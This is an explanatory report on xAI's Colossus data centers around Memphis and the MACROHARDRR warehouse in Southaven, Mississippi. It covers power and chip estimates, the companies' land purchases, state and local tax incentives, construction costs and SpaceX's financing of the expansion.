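# MACROHARDRR and the expansion of xAI's Colossus data centers from Memphis into Mississippi

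## xAI, the Colossus data centers and the units used to measure them

MACROHARDRR is a data center in a former logistics warehouse at 2400 Stateline Road West in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line south of Memphis. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI bought the warehouse in December 2025. In January 2026 it promised to spend more than $20 billion on a data center there and on further computing infrastructure in Southaven. According to the Mississippi governor's office, the company expected to begin operations in February 2026. Musk said the purchase would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts.

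The building belongs to Colossus 2, the second of two complexes that xAI set up around Memphis to train its AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents, estimates that by the end of November 2026 the computing equipment in Colossus 2 could draw 1,246 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts. No other known AI data center was as large. Colossus 1, the older complex, adds 340 megawatts, bringing the total to about 1.6 gigawatts, still short of 2 gigawatts.

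### The company and its names

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and that November the company released Grok, a chatbot that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The name Grok now covers a family of models that produce text, images and video. In March 2025 xAI merged with X Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), in a share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion. On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI, again for shares, at a valuation of $250 billion. xAI's operating loss for 2025 was $6.4 billion, on revenue of $3.2 billion. By the end of March 2026 all 11 of the founding researchers had left.

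The acquisition made it easier to check what the company has built, because SpaceX had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in June 2026. The S-1 gives chip counts and megawatts for parts of Colossus 2. SpaceX is legally answerable to investors for these figures, so they deserve more weight than Musk's posts on X, where he makes most of his announcements about the site.

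xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and kept it for about three months. In late September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on October 4 Musk announced on X that he preferred the new term. When a user asked about renaming the company SpaceXSI, Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change" (Pearl, 2026, *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*). The company changed the name on its website and in its legal terms within the month. Accounts of the data centers since the acquisition still usually call the company SpaceXAI.

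Local records often show none of these names. An affiliate called CTC Property LLC bought the first Colossus 2 building in Memphis, and another, MZX Tech LLC, acquires land in Southaven. Someone who searches county deeds or state permits for "xAI" can easily miss the company's largest projects.

### An empty factory in Memphis

xAI looked for a vacant building to house Colossus 1 because Musk had heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months to build. It considered seven or eight other sites before Musk settled on Memphis, in about a week, in March 2024. The building was a 785,000-square-foot factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. Work could start at once because the walls and roof were already standing. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced the project in June 2024. Many residents, as well as members of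 the city council, heard of it only that day or the day before.

xAI says construction took 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, with a new road on the site, and puts the first 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in operation by September 2, 131 days later. The two counts roughly agree, given that both depend on how the start and finish are defined. They are not fully independent, since Epoch AI's timeline also draws on xAI's disclosures. By February 2025 the building held 200,000 chips, and in July xAI added 30,000 of a newer type. Colossus 1's capacity has changed little since then, but Anthropic now rents all of it.

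The old factory had a grid connection of only 8 megawatts, a small fraction of what the machines needed, so xAI made up the difference with portable generators and turbines burning natural gas. The grid connection grew to 150 megawatts in November 2024, but aerial images from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site.

Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the result as a repeatable method of quickly installing standardized racks of liquid-cooled computers in an existing industrial building, with the power supply lagging behind. Colossus 2 repeated all of this, including the power delay, on a larger scale.

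### Colossus 2 and its sites

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a neighborhood in south Memphis, for about $80 million. The purchase also included two neighboring plots, about 100 acres in all, according to the data center directory Baxtel's *xAI*, which lists the property as Macrohard. The name often causes confusion because Macrohard is also Musk's project for a software company run by AI agents, and MACROHARDRR, which Musk sometimes writes "Macroharder", is a separate building in Mississippi.

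Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* show how the first building came into use. Crews began clearing land beside the warehouse at the end of February 2025. By September 8 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, outdoor units that remove heat from the computers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. Several gas turbines were in place across the state line in Southaven, at a former Duke Energy power plant, but were not yet fully connected. By October 19 they appeared to be connected, and Epoch AI takes that as the date when the first group of chips, about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, came online.

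That was less than eight months after the land clearing. Colossus 1 had taken a little over four months, but the first stage of Colossus 2 had nearly three times its initial computing capacity. Colossus 2 depended on Mississippi from the start, because its computers were in Tennessee but its turbines were in Southaven. Epoch AI suggests this arrangement may have been a way to get faster approval to run the turbines. When xAI bought the MACROHARDRR warehouse that December, it was moving computers into the state where it already generated its electricity.

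Around the end of October 2026, Musk wrote that two more data centers were on course to operate, Gun Range by the end of November and Spam in December. Spam takes its name from the canned-meat plant that it will eventually replace, according to Harress (2026) in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. In September, Southaven approved plans for a data center of roughly 660,000 square feet directly across from the power plant, as Strebig (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*. This is probably Gun Range, since the city trained its police and firefighters on the 51-acre site, which is on the Mississippi stretch of Tulane Road.

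| Site | State | Former use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | Electrolux appliance factory | Data center, running since 2024 |
| Macrohard building | Tennessee | Warehouse | First data center of Colossus 2 |
| MACROHARDRR | Mississippi | Logistics warehouse | Data center of Colossus 2 |
| Minihard | Near the state line | — | Data center of Colossus 2 |
| Gun Range | Mississippi | Police and fire training ground (inferred) | Data center of Colossus 2 |
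| Spam | Mississippi | Canned-meat plant | Data center of Colossus 2 |
| Southaven power plant | Mississippi | Duke Energy power plant | Gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 |

Whether these buildings are one data center or several depends on the definition. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. The buildings can be in different states and don't need to share a network. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 therefore covers the whole complex, not just MACROHARDRR.

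### Chips and what they do

The machines inside these buildings are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips work just as well for the arithmetic of AI models.

That arithmetic is used for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when Grok answers a question. A large training run needs thousands of GPUs constantly exchanging results, so engineers connect them with fast cables and switches into a cluster that works on the job as a single computer. Inference is easier to divide because each user's question can be processed separately. The same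 GPUs can do both, so a company can build a data center to train its own model and later rent it to a competitor.

Nvidia's GB200 combines two GPUs with a CPU, so "110,000 GB200" could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that people in the industry usually use such numbers to count single GPUs. The S-1 supports that reading, since it gives about 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 processors. That is 1.9 kilowatts each, which is about right for one GPU with its share of the server and far too little for two.

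### From one GPU to a building

A watt measures how fast something uses energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, roughly what a small electric heater draws. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Most disputes over the size of a data center arise because people use watts to measure different things. IT power is the most that the GPU servers can draw together with the other computers, storage and network switches that serve them. Facility power is larger because it also includes cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. Generating capacity is the most that the turbines at a site can produce. At a site with no other supply, it has to be larger than facility power because turbines break down and need maintenance.

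One of the GPUs in Colossus 2 can serve as an example. According to the S-1, the second cluster there has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors and 220 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers. Dividing one by the other gives 2,000 watts for each GPU, including its share of the server's memory, ordinary processors and internal networking. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment. To get from IT power to facility power it multiplies by the ratio between the two at peak load, for which it assumes 1.2 at the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere unless it has better evidence. So:

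- 2,000 watts × 1.14 = 2,280 watts of IT power for one GPU
- 2,280 watts × 110,000 GPUs = about 251 megawatts of IT power
- 251 megawatts × 1.4 = about 351 megawatts of facility power

The same cluster can thus fairly be described as a 220-megawatt, 251-megawatt or 351-megawatt project. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on an assumed ratio; with a ratio of 1.2, it would be about 301 megawatts. Including generating capacity can widen the range further. In early 2025, Colossus 1 had about 278 megawatts of IT power, while the 35 turbines in the aerial images could produce a total of 422 megawatts, in addition to the power the site drew from the grid.

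All of these are capacities, the most a site can draw or produce. Average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because machines sit idle or undergo maintenance.

The calculation above works only where a company has disclosed its chips. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat the units can remove. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so if the estimate is 1,000 megawatts, the true value could easily be 750 or 1,350.

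Megawatts are also a poor measure of how much calculation a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, about 2 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use this low-precision format. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the cluster of 110,000 GB300s comes to about 278,000.

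Colossus 1 uses older chips and has about 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 megawatts, or about 810 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,475,000 on 1,246 megawatts, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. It has less than four times the power of Colossus 1 but more than five times the computing capacity. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak performance in one number format, whereas inference often uses others. They also do not account for memory or the network between the chips, either of which can keep a real job well below the peak.

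## Buying the Southaven warehouse and the sites around it

On December 23, 2025, the xAI affiliate MZX Tech LLC bought the warehouse at 2400 Stateline Road, according to property records cited by Our Tupelo, a Mississippi news site. On December 30, The Information, a technology publication, reported that xAI had bought a building outside Memphis for a third very large data center. It cited property records and a person with direct knowledge of the project. Musk wrote on X the same day, "xAI has bought a third building called MACROHARDRR." He did not give the location, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, but the address was in the county's records.

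MZX Tech had been linked to xAI earlier, after it bought the former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven that July. DeSoto County News' *xAI buys Southaven property* (2025) traced the buyer through the paperwork. MZX Tech was based in Wyoming, but its address in the documents was a California location connected to another xAI affiliate. Its representative in the agreements for power lines was Michael Liberatore, then xAI's chief financial officer. Readers of those documents could have recognized the buyer of the warehouse a week before Musk named it.

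In early December, someone posted a satellite image of the first Colossus 2 building with "Macrohard" painted on its roof, and Musk replied "MACROHARDER coming soon," according to The Decoder, a German technology site. xAI therefore probably had the next building in mind some weeks before the deed.

The warehouse has a little over 800,000 square feet. GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other businesses, previously occupied it. After xAI bought two of its local spaces, GXO leased 863,176 square feet of replacement space in neighboring Olive Branch, according to Daily Memphian's *GXO Logistics leasing bulk warehouse in Olive Branch* (2026).

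### The missing price

The price xAI paid for the warehouse is not on the public record because Mississippi does not record property sale prices. Deeds there can carry a placeholder instead. SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, explained that the placeholder for the power plant was "the sum of ten dollars." Bakken, who covered that sale for DeSoto County News, mistook it for the price and wrote that the site was "apparently bought for just $10."

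Sale prices are public in Tennessee, and two sales there give a rough idea of the Southaven warehouse's price. At the roughly $80 per square foot that xAI paid for the first Colossus 2 building and its land, the warehouse would have cost about $65 million. SpaceX paid $185 million for the Colossus 1 building, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. The same price per square foot would put the warehouse at about $190 million, but that is probably too high. The seller had bought the Colossus 1 building, an old factory, for $35 million in 2023, before xAI filled it with computers that would have been very costly to move.

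Even $190 million is less than 1 percent of the $20 billion that xAI promised to spend in Southaven. The price can hardly have influenced xAI's decision to buy the building, which depended on how soon the company could fill it with chips.

### A standing building or bare land

Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, according to Scientific American. For a building with 200 megawatts of computers, that is $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, or $170 million to $200 million a month. Opening one month sooner would bring in about as much as SpaceX paid for the Colossus 1 building. These figures are revenue, not profit, and they assume that somebody pays for the computing. In December 2025, xAI wanted the computers mainly for its own models, which were earning little. Still, revenue on that scale gives a company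 in a hurry a reason to accept a building designed as a warehouse.

Zoning also favored a warehouse. Southaven's rules for industrial land allow storage warehouses, including ones for "data storage," which the city interprets as allowing data centers, Strebig reported. Olive Branch's planning director, Venard Asongayi, has criticized this kind of wording in Southaven and Memphis because a data center can have very different needs from an ordinary warehouse. A data center can draw as much power as a city and needs large cooling equipment outdoors, while a warehouse of the same size uses little electricity and makes little noise.

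Converting existing buildings limits the owner to what is for sale nearby, with walls and floors laid out for another use. By 2026 SpaceXAI was also planning new construction on the police and fire training ground. If that data center is Gun Range, as seems likely, Musk's target date left only three months between the city's approval in September and the start of operation. Either preparations began well before the vote, or Musk was counting the data center as operational once the first part of the building was running.

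### Mississippi or Tennessee

The strongest reason to buy this warehouse was its location, since a building in the same cluster as Colossus 2 could use much of what xAI was already installing. The warehouse is 0.38 miles from the first Colossus 2 building, according to Baxtel, while Colossus 1 is about 8 miles from that building. The power plant is about 1.5 miles from the Memphis site, by Bakken's estimate, and xAI had already obtained the right to build transmission lines there. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published images of the medium-voltage lines between the plant and Colossus 2.

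Mississippi's regulators, often given as another reason, explain well why the turbines were put in the state but do little to explain why xAI put computers there too. MZX Tech completed its purchase of the power plant in mid-July 2025. By July 29 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) had written to the company about its turbines, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*. The department treated them as temporary equipment that needed no air permit for up to a year. But the first Colossus 2 building, in Tennessee, was already running on turbines in Mississippi, so xAI could have powered another building on the Memphis side the same way. It did choose a Memphis address for Minihard, another data center in the complex.

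Mississippi's advantages for the computers themselves were taxes and politics. At the announcement in January, xAI's new chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, gave much of the credit for the project to the state's "responsiveness and cooperation," SuperTalk reported. Having sites in two states also protects the company if one of them opposes it. Daily Memphian's *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business* noted in September 2026 that a moratorium in Memphis would not stop construction in DeSoto County, Mississippi, which includes Southaven. The dispute over a moratorium came too late to have influenced the purchase, although xAI had faced opposition in Memphis since 2024.

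### The announcement of January 8

Governor Tate Reeves presented the project in Southaven on January 8, 2026, sixteen days after the purchase. His office called the project the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history and said it would create hundreds of permanent jobs in DeSoto County (*Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, 2026). Reeves also spoke of thousands of indirect jobs with subcontractors. The data center was to begin operating in February.

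The opening date looks unlikely even by xAI's standards. The end of February was 67 days after the purchase. xAI had needed 122 days for Colossus 1, by its own count, and about seven months from buying the first Colossus 2 building to switching on its first group of chips. A week before the announcement, The Information had reported that work on converting the warehouse would start in 2026.

On September 4, more than eight months after the purchase, Strebig still listed MACROHARDRR as under construction, while Colossus 1 and the first Colossus 2 building were operational. A data center can start running in one hall while builders finish the next, so some machines may already have been on. Even so, the conversion had taken longer than the one on Tulane Road, the closest precedent.

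The expected number of jobs fell short of the promised number almost from the start. Harress, citing a Mississippi Today article published on the day of the announcement, gives a figure of 100 jobs for the whole Southaven development, which he expects to include six data centers. This figure is also a forecast. If it is right, xAI will have invested $200 million per permanent job. Data centers need many electricians, pipefitters and other workers during construction, but few people to run them afterward.

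### What the state gave up

xAI did not negotiate a tax deal of its own with the state. Bill Cork, who heads the Mississippi Development Authority, the state's agency for attracting business, said the company was using the same incentives as other data centers, according to Corder and Tyson (2026), in *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*. An Associated Press story in Newsday attributed the tax breaks to a law passed in 2024, but that seems to be a mix-up. The 2024 law was a package for Amazon, and a company has to create 1,000 jobs to qualify for it.

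Lin (2026) explains in *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* that the standard program is much easier to enter. A company must invest at least $20 million and create at least 20 full-time jobs that pay 125 percent of the average state wage, or about $62,000 a year. In return, it pays no sales or use tax for ten years on certain construction materials and on the equipment it needs to run the data center. (Use tax is the equivalent of sales tax for goods that a company buys in another state and brings home.) The tax breaks also cover corporate income tax and franchise tax, a charge on a company's capital.

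Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks business subsidies, told Lin that these thresholds belong to "an industry that doesn't exist anymore." The legislature set them in 2019, when it lowered the minimum investment from $50 million to $20 million and the minimum number of jobs from 50 to 20. xAI has promised to invest a thousand times the current minimum. The low minimums also limit what the state can enforce. Mississippi requires contracts that let it recover money, reviews the companies every year and can withdraw the exemption, but a company that meets the minimums satisfies the statute. Unless xAI's contract requires more, the tax break does not depend on the "hundreds of permanent jobs" the governor predicted.

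How much revenue Mississippi will forgo is unknown. The development authority did not immediately answer when the Associated Press asked in January. The state's general sales tax is 7 percent, so exempting $1 billion of servers that would otherwise be taxed at the full rate costs the state $70 million. If such equipment made up $15 billion of the promised $20 billion, an assumption made only for illustration, the state would forgo about $1.05 billion. That figure leaves out income and franchise tax.

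Other states have published the cost of their tax exemptions for data centers. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that Virginia gives up about $1.9 billion a year. Lin writes that Georgia's state auditors put its loss at $474 million in fiscal year 2025 and estimated that 70 percent of the data centers would have come without the exemption. The auditors also found that the exemption had added over $1.2 billion in value to the state's economy.

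Mississippi's development authority argues that the state loses none of this, because it would have collected nothing if the companies had gone elsewhere. That is hard to test for most data centers, but xAI is an unusual case. The company already owned a power plant in Southaven and was unlikely to leave the area, but it could have put the computers in Tennessee, a short walk away. So the exemption may have affected which state got the building, even if it did little to bring xAI to the region. Thirty-eight states offer some tax incentive for data centers, so refusing one would put Mississippi at a disadvantage. That may change, because about two dozen of the 38 were considering cutting theirs back in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026).

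### What Southaven and DeSoto County can expect

Property tax matters more to local residents, since it provides about three-quarters of a typical Mississippi county's revenue. Southaven and DeSoto County have both signed fee-in-lieu agreements with xAI. Such an agreement replaces a company's property tax with a negotiated fee, which can be as low as one-third of the tax it would have owed. The school district, the city and the county divide the money according to their tax rates.

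According to Lin, an agreement can run for up to 30 years, but each piece of property can have the discount for only 10. This limits the savings on a building but hardly matters for servers, because companies replace them every few years and the new machines get a new ten-year term. Much of a data center's most valuable property could therefore stay at the reduced rate for the full 30 years.

A third of a very large bill can still be a lot of money for a small city. Amazon expects to pay Madison County, in central Mississippi, about $28 million in 2027 for its five completed data centers, and over $1 billion in the first ten years as it opens more. Amazon must also create 700 jobs by 2036 and invest $10 billion by 2030, or pay the county a higher fee. No other Mississippi county has linked its fee to such benchmarks or published the payments it expects. Southaven residents know that their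 city gave xAI a discount, but they cannot work out how much it costs them or how much the city will receive.

### Memphis and its fund for residents

Memphis did not formally give xAI a tax break. In April 2025 the company was expected to pay more than $30 million in property taxes to the city and Shelby County together, according to the Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes*, but the newspaper concluded that the result still amounted to a tax break. xAI and the Greater Memphis Chamber had spoken of a $12 billion investment, while the tax was calculated on $2.2 billion, a figure quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Paying Far Less in Local Taxes Than Forecasted*. That is about 18 percent of the announced amount. The comparison is rough because announced spending and taxable property are different things, but it gives reason to doubt that Southaven will receive a third of the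 tax on $20 billion.

Memphis, by contrast, reserves part of its tax revenue from Colossus 1 for residents under a city law called the Community Benefit Ordinance. In November 2026, the city announced its first major use of the fund, worth $3.26 million. The first $2 million will go to home repairs for people on low incomes, with up to $25,000 for each household, according to Haslam (2026), in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*. That is enough for 80 homes if each receives the maximum. The program is small for a city of more than 600,000 people, but anyone can check whether the repairs happen. For Southaven, the governor's office promised revenue for police, firefighters, schools and parks but didn't give an amount.

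### The police training ground and the Spam plant

When SpaceXAI wanted land that the city of Southaven owned, the city was in a stronger position than a private seller. MZX Tech obtained the city's 51-acre police and fire training ground at 8425 Tulane Road in exchange for 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million to build new facilities, according to city documents that Strebig cites. The terms are public because the seller was a public body, unlike the price of the MACROHARDRR warehouse.

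The terms look favorable to Southaven. The cash alone comes to about $780,000 an acre, nearly what xAI paid per acre for its first Colossus 2 property in Memphis, which included a large warehouse. Southaven also got more land than it gave up. But the city has to replace its training facilities out of the $40 million.

On September 1, 2026, the mayor and Board of Aldermen approved the design of a data center on the site. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against it, was concerned that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished," but did not object to the price, saying, "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse." Hoots was also unhappy that the state had given the company until July 2027 to remove its temporary turbines, and wanted an ordinance on data centers because the city otherwise had no control over them. Olive Branch had adopted significant restrictions on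 data centers two weeks earlier. Southaven's existing zoning allowed the project, and its planning commission had unanimously approved the site plans.

The Spam site is eventually to replace a Hormel Foods plant. Harress asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and MDEQ to confirm the plans, and none provided answers. Musk then announced the site on X, but no price is public. A December start is hard to reconcile with replacing the plant "eventually," unless the first computers go into the existing building or onto the land around it.

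In September 2026 the company also offered to buy out Southaven residents on condition that they did not join a lawsuit against it over noise from the power plant, according to Ireland (2026) in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue*. The offer covered an entire neighborhood of 418 homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center*. County records for October show three homes and several acres of land passing to a SpaceXAI affiliate, according to Royer (2026) in *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*.

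## What the $20 billion covers and who pays

Most of the $20 billion that xAI promised to spend in Southaven will go to chips. SpaceX reports its capital spending by business segment, not by site, so outsiders can't calculate the total spent in Southaven. They can still estimate what $20 billion should buy and check whether the company can raise that much.

### Chips, power, cooling and the building

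A typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing hardware, including networking, makes up $30 billion of that, or 68 percent. The other $14 billion pays for electrical and mechanical equipment, the building, construction labor and land.

*Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a compilation of industry figures, breaks down the non-computing costs of a standard American data center. Combining its percentages with Epoch AI's gives a rough budget for $20 billion:

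| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $13.6 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $2.5–2.9 billion |
| Fitting out the building and other costs | $1.3–1.6 billion |
| Cooling | $1.3 billion |
| Building shell and land | $1.1–1.3 billion |

The brokerage firm Bernstein Research estimates that GPUs alone account for about 39 percent of a total cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, according to the blog Techflie (2025). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports from the same analysis that mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third. That leaves a little over a quarter for networking, storage, the other parts of the servers and the building. GPUs are therefore the largest single item even without the rest of the server. The gap between Bernstein's $35 billion and Epoch AI's $44 billion probably comes mostly from different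 units, since Epoch AI's figure falls to about $30 billion when measured per gigawatt of facility power.

The Southaven warehouse probably cost less than $190 million, far below the $1.1 billion or more that the table gives for a building. Power probably costs more than at a typical site because the company has to provide its own. Epoch AI assumes a grid connection in its model of a one-gigawatt data center and expects on-site generation to raise construction costs. SpaceX plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Cooling may also cost more than the table suggests, since liquid cooling adds $1.5 million to $2 million per megawatt.

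### What $20 billion would buy

Epoch AI also models the cost of Colossus 2 as it grows. Between April 6 and June 15, 2026, Epoch AI's estimate rose from $18.6 billion to $35.8 billion, while its estimate of IT power rose from 490 to 946 megawatts. The cost of the added capacity works out as follows:

- $35.8 billion − $18.6 billion = $17.2 billion
- 946 megawatts − 490 megawatts = 456 megawatts
- $17.2 billion ÷ 456 megawatts = about $38 million per megawatt
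- $20 billion ÷ $38 million per megawatt = about 530 megawatts

Epoch AI links this expansion to a passage in the S-1 about at least 220,000 additional GB300 GPUs. Dividing $17.2 billion by 220,000 gives about $78,000 per GPU, including its share of the building, power and cooling.

The $17.2 billion can't be treated as the cost of MACROHARDRR. Epoch AI numbers the buildings of Colossus 2 and doesn't use that name. Building 3 was still getting its roof in June, and the Southaven warehouse already had one when xAI bought it, so the warehouse may be Building 2. But Building 1 was also getting more cooling equipment that spring, so some of the new chips may have gone there. Local reporting still listed MACROHARDRR as under construction in September. The 530 megawatts aren't for MACROHARDRR alone either, because that estimate is for the entire $20 billion promise, which covers more than one building.

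Epoch AI seems to calculate its dollar figures by multiplying capacity by a standard cost, so they also don't show what the company paid. The ratio of cost to capacity was already about $38 million per megawatt in October 2025, when the estimate was $9.1 billion for 239 megawatts, and it is the same in the projection for 2027. If Epoch AI's power estimate is wrong, its cost estimate will be wrong in the same proportion, and it won't reflect any discount SpaceXAI gets from Nvidia.

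### The deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt

An earlier draft of the S-1 gave a cost 14 times lower. It put the first two clusters of Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, which relies on the research firm PitchBook's review of the draft. SpaceX left the figure out of the published version.

The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt cannot include the chips. The two clusters have 430 megawatts of compute power and 220,000 GPUs, so at that rate they would have cost $1.16 billion, or about $5,300 per GPU, including the building, power and cooling. At Epoch AI's typical rate, the computing hardware alone would cost about $13 billion. The full cost also cannot be $1.16 billion because, according to SpaceX's accounts, xAI owed $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 on AI equipment that it had sold and leased back.

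Morningstar describes $2.7 million per megawatt as roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million. The building, power and cooling usually cost $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, excluding computers, so the draft was probably giving the cost of that infrastructure. Even so, $2.7 million is very low. Reusing a warehouse would explain some of the difference, and the figure may also leave out equipment that xAI rented, such as turbines.

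Morningstar concludes that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. That is slightly more than the $1.16 billion cost of the site, but that cost excludes the computers Anthropic is paying to use. The rent also covers capacity in Colossus 1, and some of it has to pay for fuel, maintenance and staff. At Epoch AI's figure of $18.6 billion for the first two clusters, recovering the cost would take 15 months even if all the rent came from those clusters and they cost nothing to run.

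A more realistic estimate uses Cleanview's figure of $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt a year. At that rate, recovering $38 million per megawatt takes more than three years, before running costs, and by then the chips may need replacing. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a one-gigawatt data center, including electricity, at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. The owner would make a good profit in the first case and lose money in the second.

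### Borrowing against the chips

Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI earned far too little to pay for Colossus 2 on its own. In October 2025 it was raising $20 billion, partly through a separate company that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI, according to Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025). The plan combined about $7.5 billion from shareholders with up to $12.5 billion in debt, and xAI would lease the chips for five years, Quartz reported. Nvidia was to invest roughly $2 billion, helping to fund purchases of its own chips. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could claim the GPUs but not xAI's other assets, according to Verdict.

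On January 6, 2026, two days before the governor's announcement in Southaven, xAI said it had closed a $20 billion funding round. The round matched the amount announced for Southaven but wasn't a budget for that project, since xAI also had to pay for its Memphis sites, staff and losses.

The S-1 describes the chip leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, a close friend of Musk and a director of SpaceX. xAI's affiliate CTC signed the leases in October 2025 and in January and April 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026). Unlike the promise to Southaven, the leases are contractual commitments, and together they oblige the company to pay close to $20 billion over their terms. Valor had collected about $1.7 billion by the end of February 2026.

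CTC sold its GPUs to Valor and leased them back. The auditors, PwC, concluded that CTC still controlled the chips, which made the arrangement a loan with the GPUs as collateral. Had it qualified as a sale, the financing would have stayed off SpaceX's balance sheet. The filing calls it a "failed sale-leaseback," an accounting term that doesn't mean the deal collapsed. SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of debt for the first transaction at the end of 2025 and $9 billion for the first two at the end of March 2026.

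Roytburg writes that SpaceX guarantees the payments. The accounts for 2025 list X.AI Corp., now a SpaceX subsidiary, as guarantor of some obligations under the first lease. Either way, SpaceX's shareholders bear much of the risk, and some of them may be paying too much. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out that the S-1 describes SpaceX's dealings with Tesla as being on terms no less favorable than those available from an unrelated company, but gives no such assurance about Valor. Investors therefore can't assume that Valor charged a market price, though the omission doesn't prove that it charged too much.

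### Loans, shares and bonds

In March 2026, a month after acquiring xAI, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company finds longer-term financing. SpaceX used about $12.5 billion to repay the social network X's loans and about $5 billion to repay xAI's own debts, some of which carried interest of 12.5 percent. It paid another $1.2 billion in penalties for repaying early. That left little more than $1 billion for everything else, including data centers. The refinancing did make borrowing cheaper from then on, as the bridge loan had an effective interest rate of 4.58 percent at the end of March.

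SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* set out a sale of about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, or $75 billion in total. The terms of the bridge loan required SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds within six months. Later in June, SpaceX sold its first bonds, raising $25 billion. According to the investor Tunguz, all of these bonds were trading below face value by August, with the longest, due in 2056, at about 91 cents on the dollar. Lenders had become more cautious about lending to SpaceX, particularly for long periods.

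### Spending and losses

The S-1 gives capital spending on AI through March 2026. Tunguz took the second-quarter figure from SpaceX's results, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure. The table shows actual rather than promised spending, but it covers all of the AI segment's sites.

| Period | Capital spending on AI | AI segment's operating result |
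|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $1.6 billion loss |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $6.4 billion loss |
| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $2.5 billion loss |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | $1.3 billion loss |
| July–September 2026 | $16.4 billion | Probably a profit |

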